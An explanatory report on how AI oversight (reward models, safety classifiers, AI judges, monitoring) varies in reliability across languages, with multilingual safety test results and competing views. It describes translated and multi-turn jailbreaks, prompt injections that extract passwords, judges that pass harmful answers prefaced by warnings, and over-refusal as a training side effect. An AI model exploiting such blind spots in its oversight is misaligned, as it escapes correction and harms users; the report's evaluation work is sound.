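# Uneven AI oversight across languages as a risk for globally deployed models

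## Where English enters the oversight of an AI model

A large language model is a program that learns to write from a vast body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and are available in most of the world. No company could employ enough people to read everything its model writes, so developers leave most of the checking to other automated systems, which score the model's answers during training, test it before release and monitor it in use.

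Oversight quality is how often these overseers, together with the human reviewers behind them, reach the right verdict. It can vary by language, and much of the variation depends on how much data each language has. English is a high-resource language, with a great deal of digital text and labelled data, which are examples that people have marked with labels such as safe or harmful. A low-resource language has little of either, even if it has tens of millions of speakers, as Swahili does.

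Suppose a mother in Dar es Salaam asks a chatbot, in Swahili, how much paracetamol she can give a feverish two-year-old. A good answer bases the dose on the child's weight and states a daily limit, while a bad one gives the adult dose in fluent, reassuring Swahili. Which answer she gets depends partly on automated verdicts at five points in the model's lifecycle.

### From preference data to live monitoring

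After a model has learned to write, developers teach it which answers people want. To do this, they collect preference data, for which a worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model and its tests, mentions workers on outside platforms who do this "preference selection" but does not give their languages. Developers can also use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs with a score, a label or a choice between two answers. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) notes that many English-centred safety projects have turned to machine-made training data of this general kind, and that researchers have explored it much less in other languages.

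Companies rarely publish their own preference data, so the best public evidence comes from arenas, websites where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of arena conversations, and found that 76.3% were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic speakers make up about 5.2%, so a proportional sample would have about 31 conversations in Arabic. The actual sample had one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian.

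The language mix differs in other arenas. English accounted for 56.4% of the prompts in *Search Arena* (2025), which covered 71 languages. The French government runs its own arena, where 89% of prompts, or about 358,000 by February 2026, were in French (*compar:IA*, 2026). The dominance of English in preference data thus depends partly on who runs the site and whom it attracts, and a public body that chooses to can change it for one language.

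Preference data then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. During reinforcement learning, the main model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model has learned from thousands of English comparisons about medicines but only a handful in Swahili, it may give the adult dose and the correct dose similar scores, in which case training does not favour the correct one.

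Outsiders can see very little of this stage. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the sources of that model's improved alignment, but does not name any language in which OpenAI checked the grading. Where developers have little data in a language, they have to rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour trained in one language, usually English, carries over to others. This transfer is uneven. Yong and colleagues cite studies in which training against toxic and biased language carried over well, but training to refuse harmful requests did not.

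A safety classifier has the narrower task of labeling a prompt or an answer as harmful or acceptable. Developers use it in testing and in the live product, where it can stop an answer before the user sees it. One family of classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard, sorts content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results for these models outside English on MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam that professional translators put into 14 languages. The classifiers did as well as the general-purpose models OpenAI compared them with. OpenAI adds that the exam does not directly assess how well they classify content under a policy, so a classifier could do well on the exam in Swahili and still fail to flag a harmful answer in that language.

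Developers next test the model before release by giving it large sets of prompts and grading the answers. The safety results in Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations. Google explicitly distinguishes these from human evaluation and from red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The "Multilingual Safety" result is a single figure for "multiple languages".

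Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with single harmful requests across 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without the extra instructions that the company adds in its own chatbot, 96.34% of the responses did not facilitate the harm. This score is averaged over all seven languages, so it can hide a bad result in one of them. With equal numbers of prompts per language, a model that scored 98% in six languages and 86% in the seventh would also average about 96.3%. The published figure doesn't show whether this happened with Opus 5.

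Average safety scores have hidden weak results in some languages for older models. Yong and colleagues took published harmlessness scores for several chatbots in ten languages and listed each chatbot's worst score alongside its average. Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, averaged 69.3 but scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. The choice of measure could also change the ranking. An early ChatGPT model scored higher than Google's PaLM-2 on average (85.6 against 82.2) but lower on the worst language (62.6 against 70.1).

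To learn how far an AI judge deserves trust in a given language, researchers show the same answers to a human annotator and compare the labels. Take 100 Swahili answers about medicines, with invented numbers. A Swahili-speaking nurse marks 80 as safe and relevant and 20 as harmful. The judge flags 12 of the harmful ones and, wrongly, 4 of the others. Four measures describe the outcome:

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
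|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy rate | Share of answers on which the AI judge and the human annotator give different labels | 12% (8 misses and 4 false alarms) |
| Sensitivity | Share of harmful answers that the judge flags | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Specificity | Share of acceptable answers that the judge passes | 95% (76 of 80) |
| Acceptability rate | Share of the model's answers that meet the stated safety and relevance criteria | 80% by the nurse's labels, 84% by the judge's |

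This judge missed two in every five harmful answers, even though its discrepancy rate was only 12%. Harmful answers are usually a small minority, so a judge can miss many of them and still agree with the annotator most of the time. False alarms also matter, because a classifier with low specificity blocks answers that people need.

Monitoring continues after release. Anthropic mentions real-time probes as well as offline monitoring and investigation. Its published test scores do not reflect any of these. OpenAI runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour on all work in which the released Astra uses tools. Neither description lists the languages in which the company has verified its monitoring.

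Human review can catch some of what these systems miss. Native-speaker escalation means sending selected cases from an automated system to a reviewer who is fluent in the language and knows its setting. Fluency alone may not be enough. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has taken on Western values. A literal translation would miss the insult. A health ministry in East Africa that wanted to test the chatbot for itself would need regional evaluation capacity, which means the people, test sets, computing and access that let institutions in a region test models in its languages.

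### Worse behaviour and weaker detection

Two separate things can go wrong for the mother in Dar es Salaam. The model may give the adult dose more often in Swahili than in English, which is a gap in behaviour. Or the overseers may catch fewer of the bad answers in Swahili than they would in English, which is a gap in oversight. The two are easy to confuse because the number of failures a test records depends both on how many there were and on how many the judge flagged.

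In a hypothetical example, a model gives 20 harmful answers in 1,000 English conversations and 30 in 1,000 Swahili conversations. A judge with 90% sensitivity flags 18 of the English answers, and a judge with 60% sensitivity flags 18 of the Swahili ones. Ignoring false alarms, the two languages look equally safe on the developer's dashboard, even though the model gave 50% more harmful answers in Swahili and 12 of them were missed, compared with 2 in English.

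Poor model behaviour in Swahili and poor judging of that behaviour also need different remedies. Better Swahili training data would address the behaviour but not the judge, so the developer would have no reliable way to confirm that the new data had worked. A better judge would at first make Swahili results look worse, because it would detect more of the existing failures.

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports that safety training can be less effective when users write in languages other than English, particularly lower-resource languages or a mixture of languages. It also reports that AI judges in a multi-government test diverged materially from human experts in several languages.

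The model, the reward model, the classifier and the judge share a source of weakness. They are typically all language models, and they learn from text and labelled examples that are plentiful in English and scarce in Swahili. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models whose main languages are English, Spanish and Catalan, reports that resources for assessing safety are heavily skewed towards English and that a model's safety does not transfer well across languages. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) describes most existing evaluation tools as English-centric, so a model may behave safely in English but break the same policy in a less-resourced language. Developers should therefore expect the judge to be weaker in the same languages as the model.

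This tendency does not always hold. Japanese has plenty of data, yet the Frontier Model Forum lists it with Telugu among the languages with the largest gaps between AI judges and human experts. Local norms and the judge's instructions may matter as well as the volume of text.

### How many users, and how much research

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (30 June 2026). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages. OpenAI assigns each person the language of the largest share of their messages and counts adults active in the week before the start of a month. The data cover free and paid individual plans but not business accounts. OpenAI's text gives no exact percentage, and outsiders cannot check the count, but the figure is current and comes from the company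 that holds the records. Of the three leading languages, only Arabic is among the seven in Anthropic's harmful-request tests, though Anthropic's users may have a different mix of languages.

The growth extends well beyond the large European languages. Among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage rise in their share of users since July 2023.

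Counting people by the language they write in may understate the need for oversight in languages other than English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compared the share of users in each country who mostly wrote to AI systems in English with the estimated share of the population able to use English. In Africa and in Asia and Oceania, English was more common in the conversations than in the population, while the reverse was generally true in Europe and the Americas. Early users may be the people who know English best, or they may write in English because they get better answers. The population estimates are noisy and do not show which explanation is right. If the first is right, later users in Africa and Asia will write more in their own languages.

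Research has not kept pace. Yong and colleagues, at Brown University and Cohere Labs, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. The publications came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which the team considers more linguistically diverse than the main machine-learning conferences. They searched abstracts for the words "safe" and "safety", then read and labelled the results by hand. They removed the 28% that had nothing to do with language-model safety, which left somewhat more than 200. They sorted these by topic and by whether a paper studied English alone, one other language, or several. Pairs of annotators who labelled the same papers agreed well, with average scores between 0.80 and 0.96 on scales where 1 is full agreement.

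English-only papers outnumbered all the others in every year, and their lead grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Most other languages appeared only in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages and so had little room for anything specific to Afrikaans. The imbalance was greatest in work on alignment and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named English as the language they studied, whereas every paper on other languages named them.

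The gap widened in absolute numbers, but the whole field was growing fast, and multilingual work grew too. The two search words will have missed papers that discuss toxicity or bias without mentioning safety, and the choice of venues excludes machine-learning conferences and unreviewed work. Since the reviewers deliberately picked the venues most open to other languages, a wider search might well have found an even larger lead for English. The count ends in 2024, but in March 2026 a second systematic review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), still listed the availability of datasets and biases in evaluation among the field's difficulties.

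Yong and colleagues also looked at what companies disclose. Among the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, 24 had a system report. Twenty of those supported a wide range of languages, and for five, the company reported safety training and red teaming in more than one language.

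## Three views of how serious the language gap is

Researchers and policy writers defend three views of how serious the language gap is, often citing the same studies. The first is that a developer that safety-tests its model in seven languages may be missing serious faults in all the others. The second is that the developer may be spending a limited budget sensibly, because the model behaves much the same in every language. The third is that the choice of languages may matter less than who decides what to test for.

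### A systemic safety risk

The fullest case for alarm comes from Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*. They work at the AI company Cohere and its research group, Cohere Labs. Cohere develops multilingual models, so it has an interest in the subject, but the team also has rare practical experience. Its Aya project brought together 3,000 collaborators in 119 countries to build data and models for languages that others had neglected. With later evidence added, the argument runs as follows:

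1. AI judges and other automated overseers make more mistakes outside English, above all in low-resource languages.
2. The models they oversee also behave worse in those languages, because the same shortage of data affects both. Harmful answers are therefore most common where overseers are least likely to catch them.
3. Developers pool their results or do not report them by language, so the published figures hide the problem.
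4. Companies release the same model almost everywhere at once, so a fault can reach many people before anyone has measured it.

Conclusion: the language gap weakens the safety of the whole system, and is more than a matter of poorer service for some users.

Peppin and colleagues say AI judges are "likely less reliable" in lower-resource languages because those languages lack data and evaluations. Newer evidence comes from a July 2025 exercise in which AI safety institutes from several governments tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated judging in the exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

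Peppin and colleagues base their account of model behaviour on 2024 research in which GPT-4 produced more harmful content and followed instructions less faithfully in low-resource languages. GPT-4 is now an old model, but some recent measurements show a similar gap. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models from several families refused, on average, 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The models often still answered harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so general confusion does not explain the drop. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, found that safeguards failed 35–55% of the time in those languages, for models that would count as about 90% safe in English.

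Much of the argument depends on models behaving worse in the same languages where judges are worse at detecting bad behaviour. The two effects then multiply, as they did in the hypothetical Swahili and English conversations. If judges were weakest in the languages where models behaved best, the effects would partly cancel out.

Peppin and colleagues also describe a "vicious cycle" that would widen the gap over time. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, which is plentiful and good in languages that already have capable models, and scarce or poor in the rest. Developers then use AI judges to check whether a new model has improved. In languages where the judge is unreliable, they cannot easily tell real improvement from noise, so they have less to guide the next round of training.

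Disclosure does little to correct this. Developers do not routinely list the languages a model supports, and the list may not match actual use. Peppin and colleagues give the example of the French company Mistral, which said its models supported only a handful of languages. Multilingual users still relied on them heavily compared with models built specifically to be multilingual.

On this view, the risk is systemic because it isn't limited to speakers of the neglected language. An attacker anywhere can translate a forbidden request into whichever language the safeguards handle worst. Harm can also occur without an attacker, when someone asks an innocent question in a language with weak safeguards, as the mother in Dar es Salaam did. Together, the 16 companies that signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024 operate in almost every country. Peppin and colleagues found no prominent mention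 of safety across languages in those commitments, or in several other international efforts of the time, and call this "a huge oversight".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this view. It reviews the science of AI risk, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. It cites a test across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The report adds that benchmarks skewed towards English leave low-resource languages understudied, which resembles the cycle that Peppin and colleagues describe. However, these findings are about what models can do, and a model that knows little about Ethiopian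 culture might still refuse a harmful request in Amharic.

Peppin and colleagues consider the problem serious but solvable. In one experiment, they trained the Aya 101 model to imitate the safe responses of a "teacher" model. Human experts then judged that harmful answers to adversarial prompts had fallen by 78–89%. They recommend that policymakers fund both translated and locally written open test sets, give researchers in poorly served regions more computing power, and press developers to report performance in each language.

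### A real but limited gap

No single author defends the whole of the less alarmed position. Its parts come from safety measurements, training experiments and industry guidance, and some of the people who supply them would reject the conclusion. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. The safety gap between languages is much smaller in recent leading models than it was in the models of 2023.
2. The gap that remains varies with the model and the type of harm, and sometimes English is the less safe language.
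3. Safety training carries over to languages that were not in the training data, so developers do not need a full set of examples for each one.
4. No developer can test thousands of languages in depth, and applying the same remedy to all of them has costs of its own.

Conclusion: developers should measure the gap and put their effort where the measurements show a need.

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of safety in English and Korean that also repeated MultiJail, an older test made up of harmful requests in ten languages. MultiJail originally showed large differences between languages. The repeat covered 13 models released in 2025 and 2026 and produced 81,900 pairs of prompts and answers. For all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and high-resource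 ones was within 1% in either direction. However, MultiJail has been public for years, so developers may have trained their models on similar prompts.

The improvement may also be confined to short exchanges. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compares an early test, in which about 83% of Swahili jailbreak attempts drew an unsafe answer, with a 2026 replication. By then, developers had largely blocked this kind of attack, which uses a single translated message. But when the attacker spread the request over several turns in the same low-resource languages, 42–71% of answers were still harmful, depending on the model and language.

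The claim that English can be the less safe language rests on *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which found this in 22 of the 61 model configurations tested. If that is right, developers cannot reliably assume that a model is less safe in other languages than in English, and would need to examine each model separately.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) supports transfer: safety training in several languages helped languages outside the training set almost as much as those in it. But in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found that training in English alone did not make models safe across 12 European languages. It is therefore more defensible to claim that training in a few well-chosen languages can provide much of the safety improvement in the others.

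Safety training can also make models less useful. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, it often increased the number of harmless prompts that models refused because they closely resembled harmful ones, and it reduced some of their ability in mathematics. A chatbot that refuses to discuss paracetamol at all would avoid giving the mother a dangerous dose but would also fail to help her. If a model already behaves well in Swahili, more safety training could leave its Swahili users worse off.

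The Frontier Model Forum warns that safety training rarely takes place outside English. But because the world has more than 7,000 languages, it suggests that developers may need to sort them into tiers. Developers would fully test languages that rank high on criteria such as number of speakers, the presence of dangerous actors and diversity of script. A second group would get basic coverage, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some targeted research. The Forum recommends testing a wider range of languages for jailbreaks, since an attacker can use a language that few ordinary users write in.

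The case for targeted effort assumes that developers can tell which languages need it. A language with a weak judge can look safe and so get too little attention. The case therefore depends on accurate measurement in the languages with the least data.

### Control rather than coverage

Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, objects to an assumption behind much of this debate. She works on AI governance at the United Nations, and published the essay in a personal capacity. Most governments and companies, she argues, treat the gap as "a problem of coverage rather than control". Coverage means how many languages a model's training data and tests include. Control means the power to decide how people collect and label language data, what counts as harm, and when a system works well enough to use. Her argument has four steps:

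1. Any claim that a model is safe or works in a language depends on someone's decision about what "safe" and "works" mean.
2. People outside the language community usually make that decision, and their categories miss harms that speakers would recognise.
3. Adding languages to the training data, or raising benchmark scores, leaves the decision in the same hands.
4. Speakers bear the consequences when a system fails, yet no major jurisdiction would stop a company from deploying a high-risk system that is reliable in one language and unreliable in theirs.

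Conclusion: wider coverage will not close the gap unless speakers gain real authority over language data and the systems built on it.

Olofsson calls the opposing assumption a "dataset fallacy", the belief that a language is included in practice if it appears in the training data. A model may translate a Yoruba sentence correctly and still be unfit to give public health advice or decide an insurance claim in Yoruba. Similarly, an answer to the paracetamol question might pass a test written abroad because the dose per kilogram is right, but a nurse in Dar es Salaam might fail it because it assumes a strength of syrup that local pharmacies do not sell.

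She cites UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark with test queries written by 155 experts from six African countries, as evidence that outsiders' categories miss local harms. Its results show that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages, and that Western safety categories miss some culturally specific harms.

She also cites an investigation by two campaigning organisations, Global Witness and Foxglove, which found before Kenya's 2022 elections that Facebook had approved advertisements in Swahili calling for ethnic violence and beheadings. This example supports her conclusion less clearly, because almost anyone would consider a call to behead people harmful. A better Swahili classifier might have caught the advertisements even if the same people controlled it.

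Adan and colleagues describe a "control gap", in which people contribute to an evaluation but have no authority over its priorities, methods, publication or continuation. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise on agents. The exercise used the lead institutes' scoring tools and framework, and according to the records, those institutes also ran the tasks. The records do not show whether Kenya wanted a larger role.

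Other writers hold parts of the same view. Okolo and Tano had already argued in *Closing the gap* (2024) that closing the divide responsibly takes more than adding languages and data. Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* calls for data governance centred on communities. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, traces the dominance of English partly to colonial governments, which in some cases imprisoned African authors for writing in their own languages. The shortage of data in those languages may therefore be partly a result of political choices.

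The concerns about safety and control can also go together. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* that safeguards weaken sharply in low-resource languages and that safety patches made in English often don't carry over. They want local communities to define harm and help reduce it.

Olofsson proposes three changes. Communities should have decision-making power over language data, rather than being consulted at most, as they are now. Laws and standards should treat unreliable performance in a relevant language as a safety risk. Benchmark scores should no longer be the main measure of inclusion. She points to Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers, whose principles include a community's right to own the data that represents it and to decide how others use it.

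She also finds it telling that the international report has no separate risk category for language. The category may be missing partly because Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced systems and left out subjects such as bias, which the previous edition had covered.

Deciding who should hold the authority is harder. Peppin and colleagues report that a few annotators often did most of the annotation for a language, even in a project as open as Aya. Labels in French might then reflect life in France and overlook Québec or Senegal. Giving control to "the community" raises the same difficulty, because someone has to choose who speaks for it. Olofsson also does not compare harm in systems with and without community control. Her case does not depend entirely on that comparison, because she regards having a say over these systems as part of what inclusion means.

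### What all three accept

All sides in this debate accept that a good English result is not enough to show that a model is safe in Swahili. They disagree about how serious the gap is, but they agree on much about how to test for it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check an AI judge separately in each language and cultural setting before relying on it, and to report results by language, dialect or script, and type of harm. Peppin and colleagues also ask for results by language, while Olofsson wants reliability in each relevant language to be a safety requirement. Zhang and colleagues, whose findings most strongly challenge the idea of a uniform gap, warn that aggregate scores obscure particular combinations of language and harm.

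The sources also agree that translation has limits. Peppin and colleagues note that a translated prompt can lose its harmful meaning, in which case a safe answer does not show that the model is safe. The Forum adds that translated English tests may miss harms that have no English equivalent. Peppin and colleagues still see a use for translation, because asking the same questions in every language makes the results comparable, but they would add locally written tests.

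All three positions leave some role for fluent speakers. Governments and companies have begun to recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages, as in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026.

### Where they part

Five questions divide them.

1. How bad are AI judges outside English? Zhang and colleagues compared an AI judge with human evaluators on 300 answers in ten languages, and the two agreed on whether an answer was safe at least 93% of the time. For languages such as Swahili, however, the humans relied on Google Translate. Adan and colleagues report much less trustworthy judging of agents in three languages. The answer may depend on the task, since a plain refusal is easier to recognise than a subtle fault in a long piece of work.

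2. Does safety training transfer? If it does, developers can train in a few languages and check the rest. If not, they need examples in each language, including those with the least data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the internal signal behind refusals carries over from some languages but not from those where safety training is weakest.

3. Are users of other languages less well protected? Most of the figures come from deliberate attacks, whereas most users are not attackers. Tests of a model alone may also differ from the experience of people using the finished product, which can have safety classifiers around it. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the classifiers or both.

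4. Would present tests reveal a gap if there were one? *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* observes that readers who learn that a company evaluated a model "across N languages" will reasonably assume that the tests approached the rigour of the English ones. Public rankings have a similar weakness where their votes come mostly from English conversations, as in the sample that *Whose Facts Count?* examined.

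5. Should better automation or more people close the gap? Those who expect the gap to shrink with better models can hope that better judges will follow. Olofsson would still object to a perfect judge if outsiders had written its definition of harm.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues for human testers on practical grounds rather than on a right to control. Automated attackers find more weaknesses than human ones on standard benchmarks, and at lower cost. But a benchmark contains only the harms its developers chose beforehand, and an automated attacker can search that list thoroughly without discovering that something is missing. Noticing the omission usually takes someone who knows the setting where the harm occurs.

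Gaikwad compares this with the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers had calibrated it mostly on people with light skin, and it read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed the error.

Developers could instead wait for reports of harm and then correct the model. Gaikwad accepts that this has helped, but points out that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. The people who could fix a harm may never learn of it if nobody reports it in English.

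Gaikwad's own experiment shows how hard it is to tell from automated tests alone how serious the gap is. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 to the 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%). A safety classifier labelled all the answers. In one group of Yoruba prompts, it labelled six of 25 answers unsafe (24%), and no Yoruba speaker has checked those six.

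The argument for local evaluators could also be wrong. Gaikwad writes that the argument would be weaker if researchers restricted an automated attacker to an English-centred list of harms and it still found local harms as often as people who live where those harms occur.

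## How reliable AI judges are outside English

A Yoruba speaker could quickly check whether the classifier in Gaikwad's experiment was right about those six answers. In the months up to February 2025, a group of governments ran this kind of check on a much larger scale, in ten languages.

### The joint government test

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that Singapore led. Kenya, Japan, South Korea and Australia took part through AI institutes or government offices, as did Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The participants wanted a common method for testing safety in many languages and wanted to know how far an AI judge could stand in for human reviewers.

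The institutes began with 699 prompts from three public test sets. Of these, 251 were prompt injections, which are meant to override a model's instructions, for example by telling it to forget them and reveal a password. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They translated prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, although they translated only part of the set into some languages.

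Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered the prompts. They were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model, which the institutes do not name, acted as judge. It decided whether each answer was acceptable and, separately, whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then answered the same two questions. Six of the ten languages had a discrepancy rate above 5%:

| Language | Discrepancy rate | An error by the judge |
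|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | In one test set, passed 59 of the 111 answers that annotators found unacceptable |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Accepted step-by-step advice on a deepfake advertising campaign because a section on ethics followed |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | Passed answers that leaked the first letter of a user's name |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Overlooked refusals unless they came at the start of the answer |
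| French | 8.3% | Passed an answer that repeated the password it was supposed to protect |
| Korean | 6.7% | Did not recognise "4ever" as equivalent to "F0r3v3r" |

English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili were at 5% or below. The ranking doesn't follow how much data each language has. The judge did worst in Japanese, a high-resource language, and agreed with annotators more often in Swahili than in French.

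Differences between the tests explain some of this. Prompt injections caused the most disagreements in every non-English language whose test included them, but the Cantonese test had none and covered only privacy and intellectual property. That made the Cantonese test easier, yet its annotator still considered the judge the most problematic part of the exercise.

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The judge accepted the answer as factual and noted the warning. The human annotator rejected it because the tone and level of detail seemed to encourage the test. A reward model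 with the same weakness would reward such answers during training.

Judges made this mistake in English too, mostly on privacy, so poor command of a language cannot be the whole explanation. The models also often replied in English to prompts in other languages, and one did so for more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts. A discrepancy rate for Telugu therefore covers all answers to Telugu prompts, including those written in English. The advice on a deepfake campaign was also in English, so the judge misjudged a text in its best language.

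Other errors were related to language or setting. Annotators noticed that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers could find impolite. A judge that looks for "I cannot" in the first line will miss a refusal that begins with an explanation. In Farsi, models declined to disclose defence secrets but then suggested sharing them through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram. The judge marked all of these answers as acceptable. It also marked a story about a town's defender who had illegal ammunition as unacceptable when the text was in Farsi and he had an Afghan name, but not when the text was in English and he was called Caleb.

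By the annotators' labels, the models themselves behaved only somewhat worse outside English. The average acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language stayed within about 10–15% of English. The gaps were larger for some harms. In Japan's own runs, prompt injections against one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, English was weaker, with an acceptability rate about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

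The Telugu annotator labelled many answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. A model that barely understands a language can therefore get a good safety score in that language, and the score may fall as the model gets better at the language.

The institutes acknowledge the exercise's limits. The results come from a single run per language. One person did all the Telugu annotation, and one did all the Farsi. Korea's four reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases and sometimes reversed their own verdicts. Both tested models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The type of error is more likely to have persisted than the rates, because warnings followed by harmful detail are hard to judge in any language.

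### What the Japanese figures show

Japan published enough detail to work out the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The figures cover 400 answers from each model to the prompts on privacy, intellectual property and crime:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to annotators | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable, according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |
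| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |

The judge never flagged an acceptable answer, but it missed more than half of the unacceptable ones. Relying on it alone would have halved the first model's measured failure rate and cut the second's by almost two-thirds. Japan's team concludes that the judge "shows promise" as a screening tool. That is generous, because screening is usually meant to set aside cases that need no further attention, and the answers this judge passed still needed checking.

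Most of the disagreements in these 800 answers were about whether an answer was a refusal, which matters less than whether it was acceptable. The judge classed 159 answers as acceptable non-refusals where annotators saw refusals, which is a harmless mistake. The judge and annotators disagreed about the acceptability of 59 answers, or 7.4%. France's results have the same pattern, with 97% agreement on acceptability and more frequent disagreement about refusals. The headline discrepancy rates appear to mix the two questions, which makes the judge look worse at recognising acceptable answers than it was. They also leave out its worst result, the share of harmful answers it missed.

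The Japanese results are hard to compare with those from other countries, for two reasons. The team used its own three-level harm scale, which may have been stricter than the labels used elsewhere. Its annotators could also see the judge's verdict and which model had written the answer. If this drew them towards the judge's view, the true number of misses was higher than reported.

### Consistency across languages

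Because human annotators are expensive, some researchers instead test a judge by showing it the same answer in several languages and checking whether its verdict changes. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges this way, including GPT-4o and Aya Expanse, a model built to be multilingual. The answers came from five tasks, including mathematics, translation and summarisation, and covered 25 languages in all.

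They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters. Each language counted as one rater. For a given answer, one takes every pair of languages and finds the share of pairs in which the judge gave the same verdict. The average over all answers is the observed agreement, P. Some agreement would occur by chance, and its expected level, Pₑ, depends on how often the judge gives each verdict overall. Kappa is then:

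κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means the verdict never changed with the language, and 0 means verdicts in different languages matched no more often than they would by chance. Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3. Simple averages of the individual results they list are lower, at about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

These figures look worse than they are, because kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and chance agreement is high when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 marked 97.7% of the answers in a reading test as correct, so its verdicts in any two languages would match 95.4% of the time by chance. They actually matched about 96.1% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.14. On summaries, GPT-4o had a much higher kappa of 0.54, but its verdicts matched across languages only about 79% of the time. A kappa of 0.3 therefore does not mean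 that 30% of the verdicts were right or that 30% of them matched.

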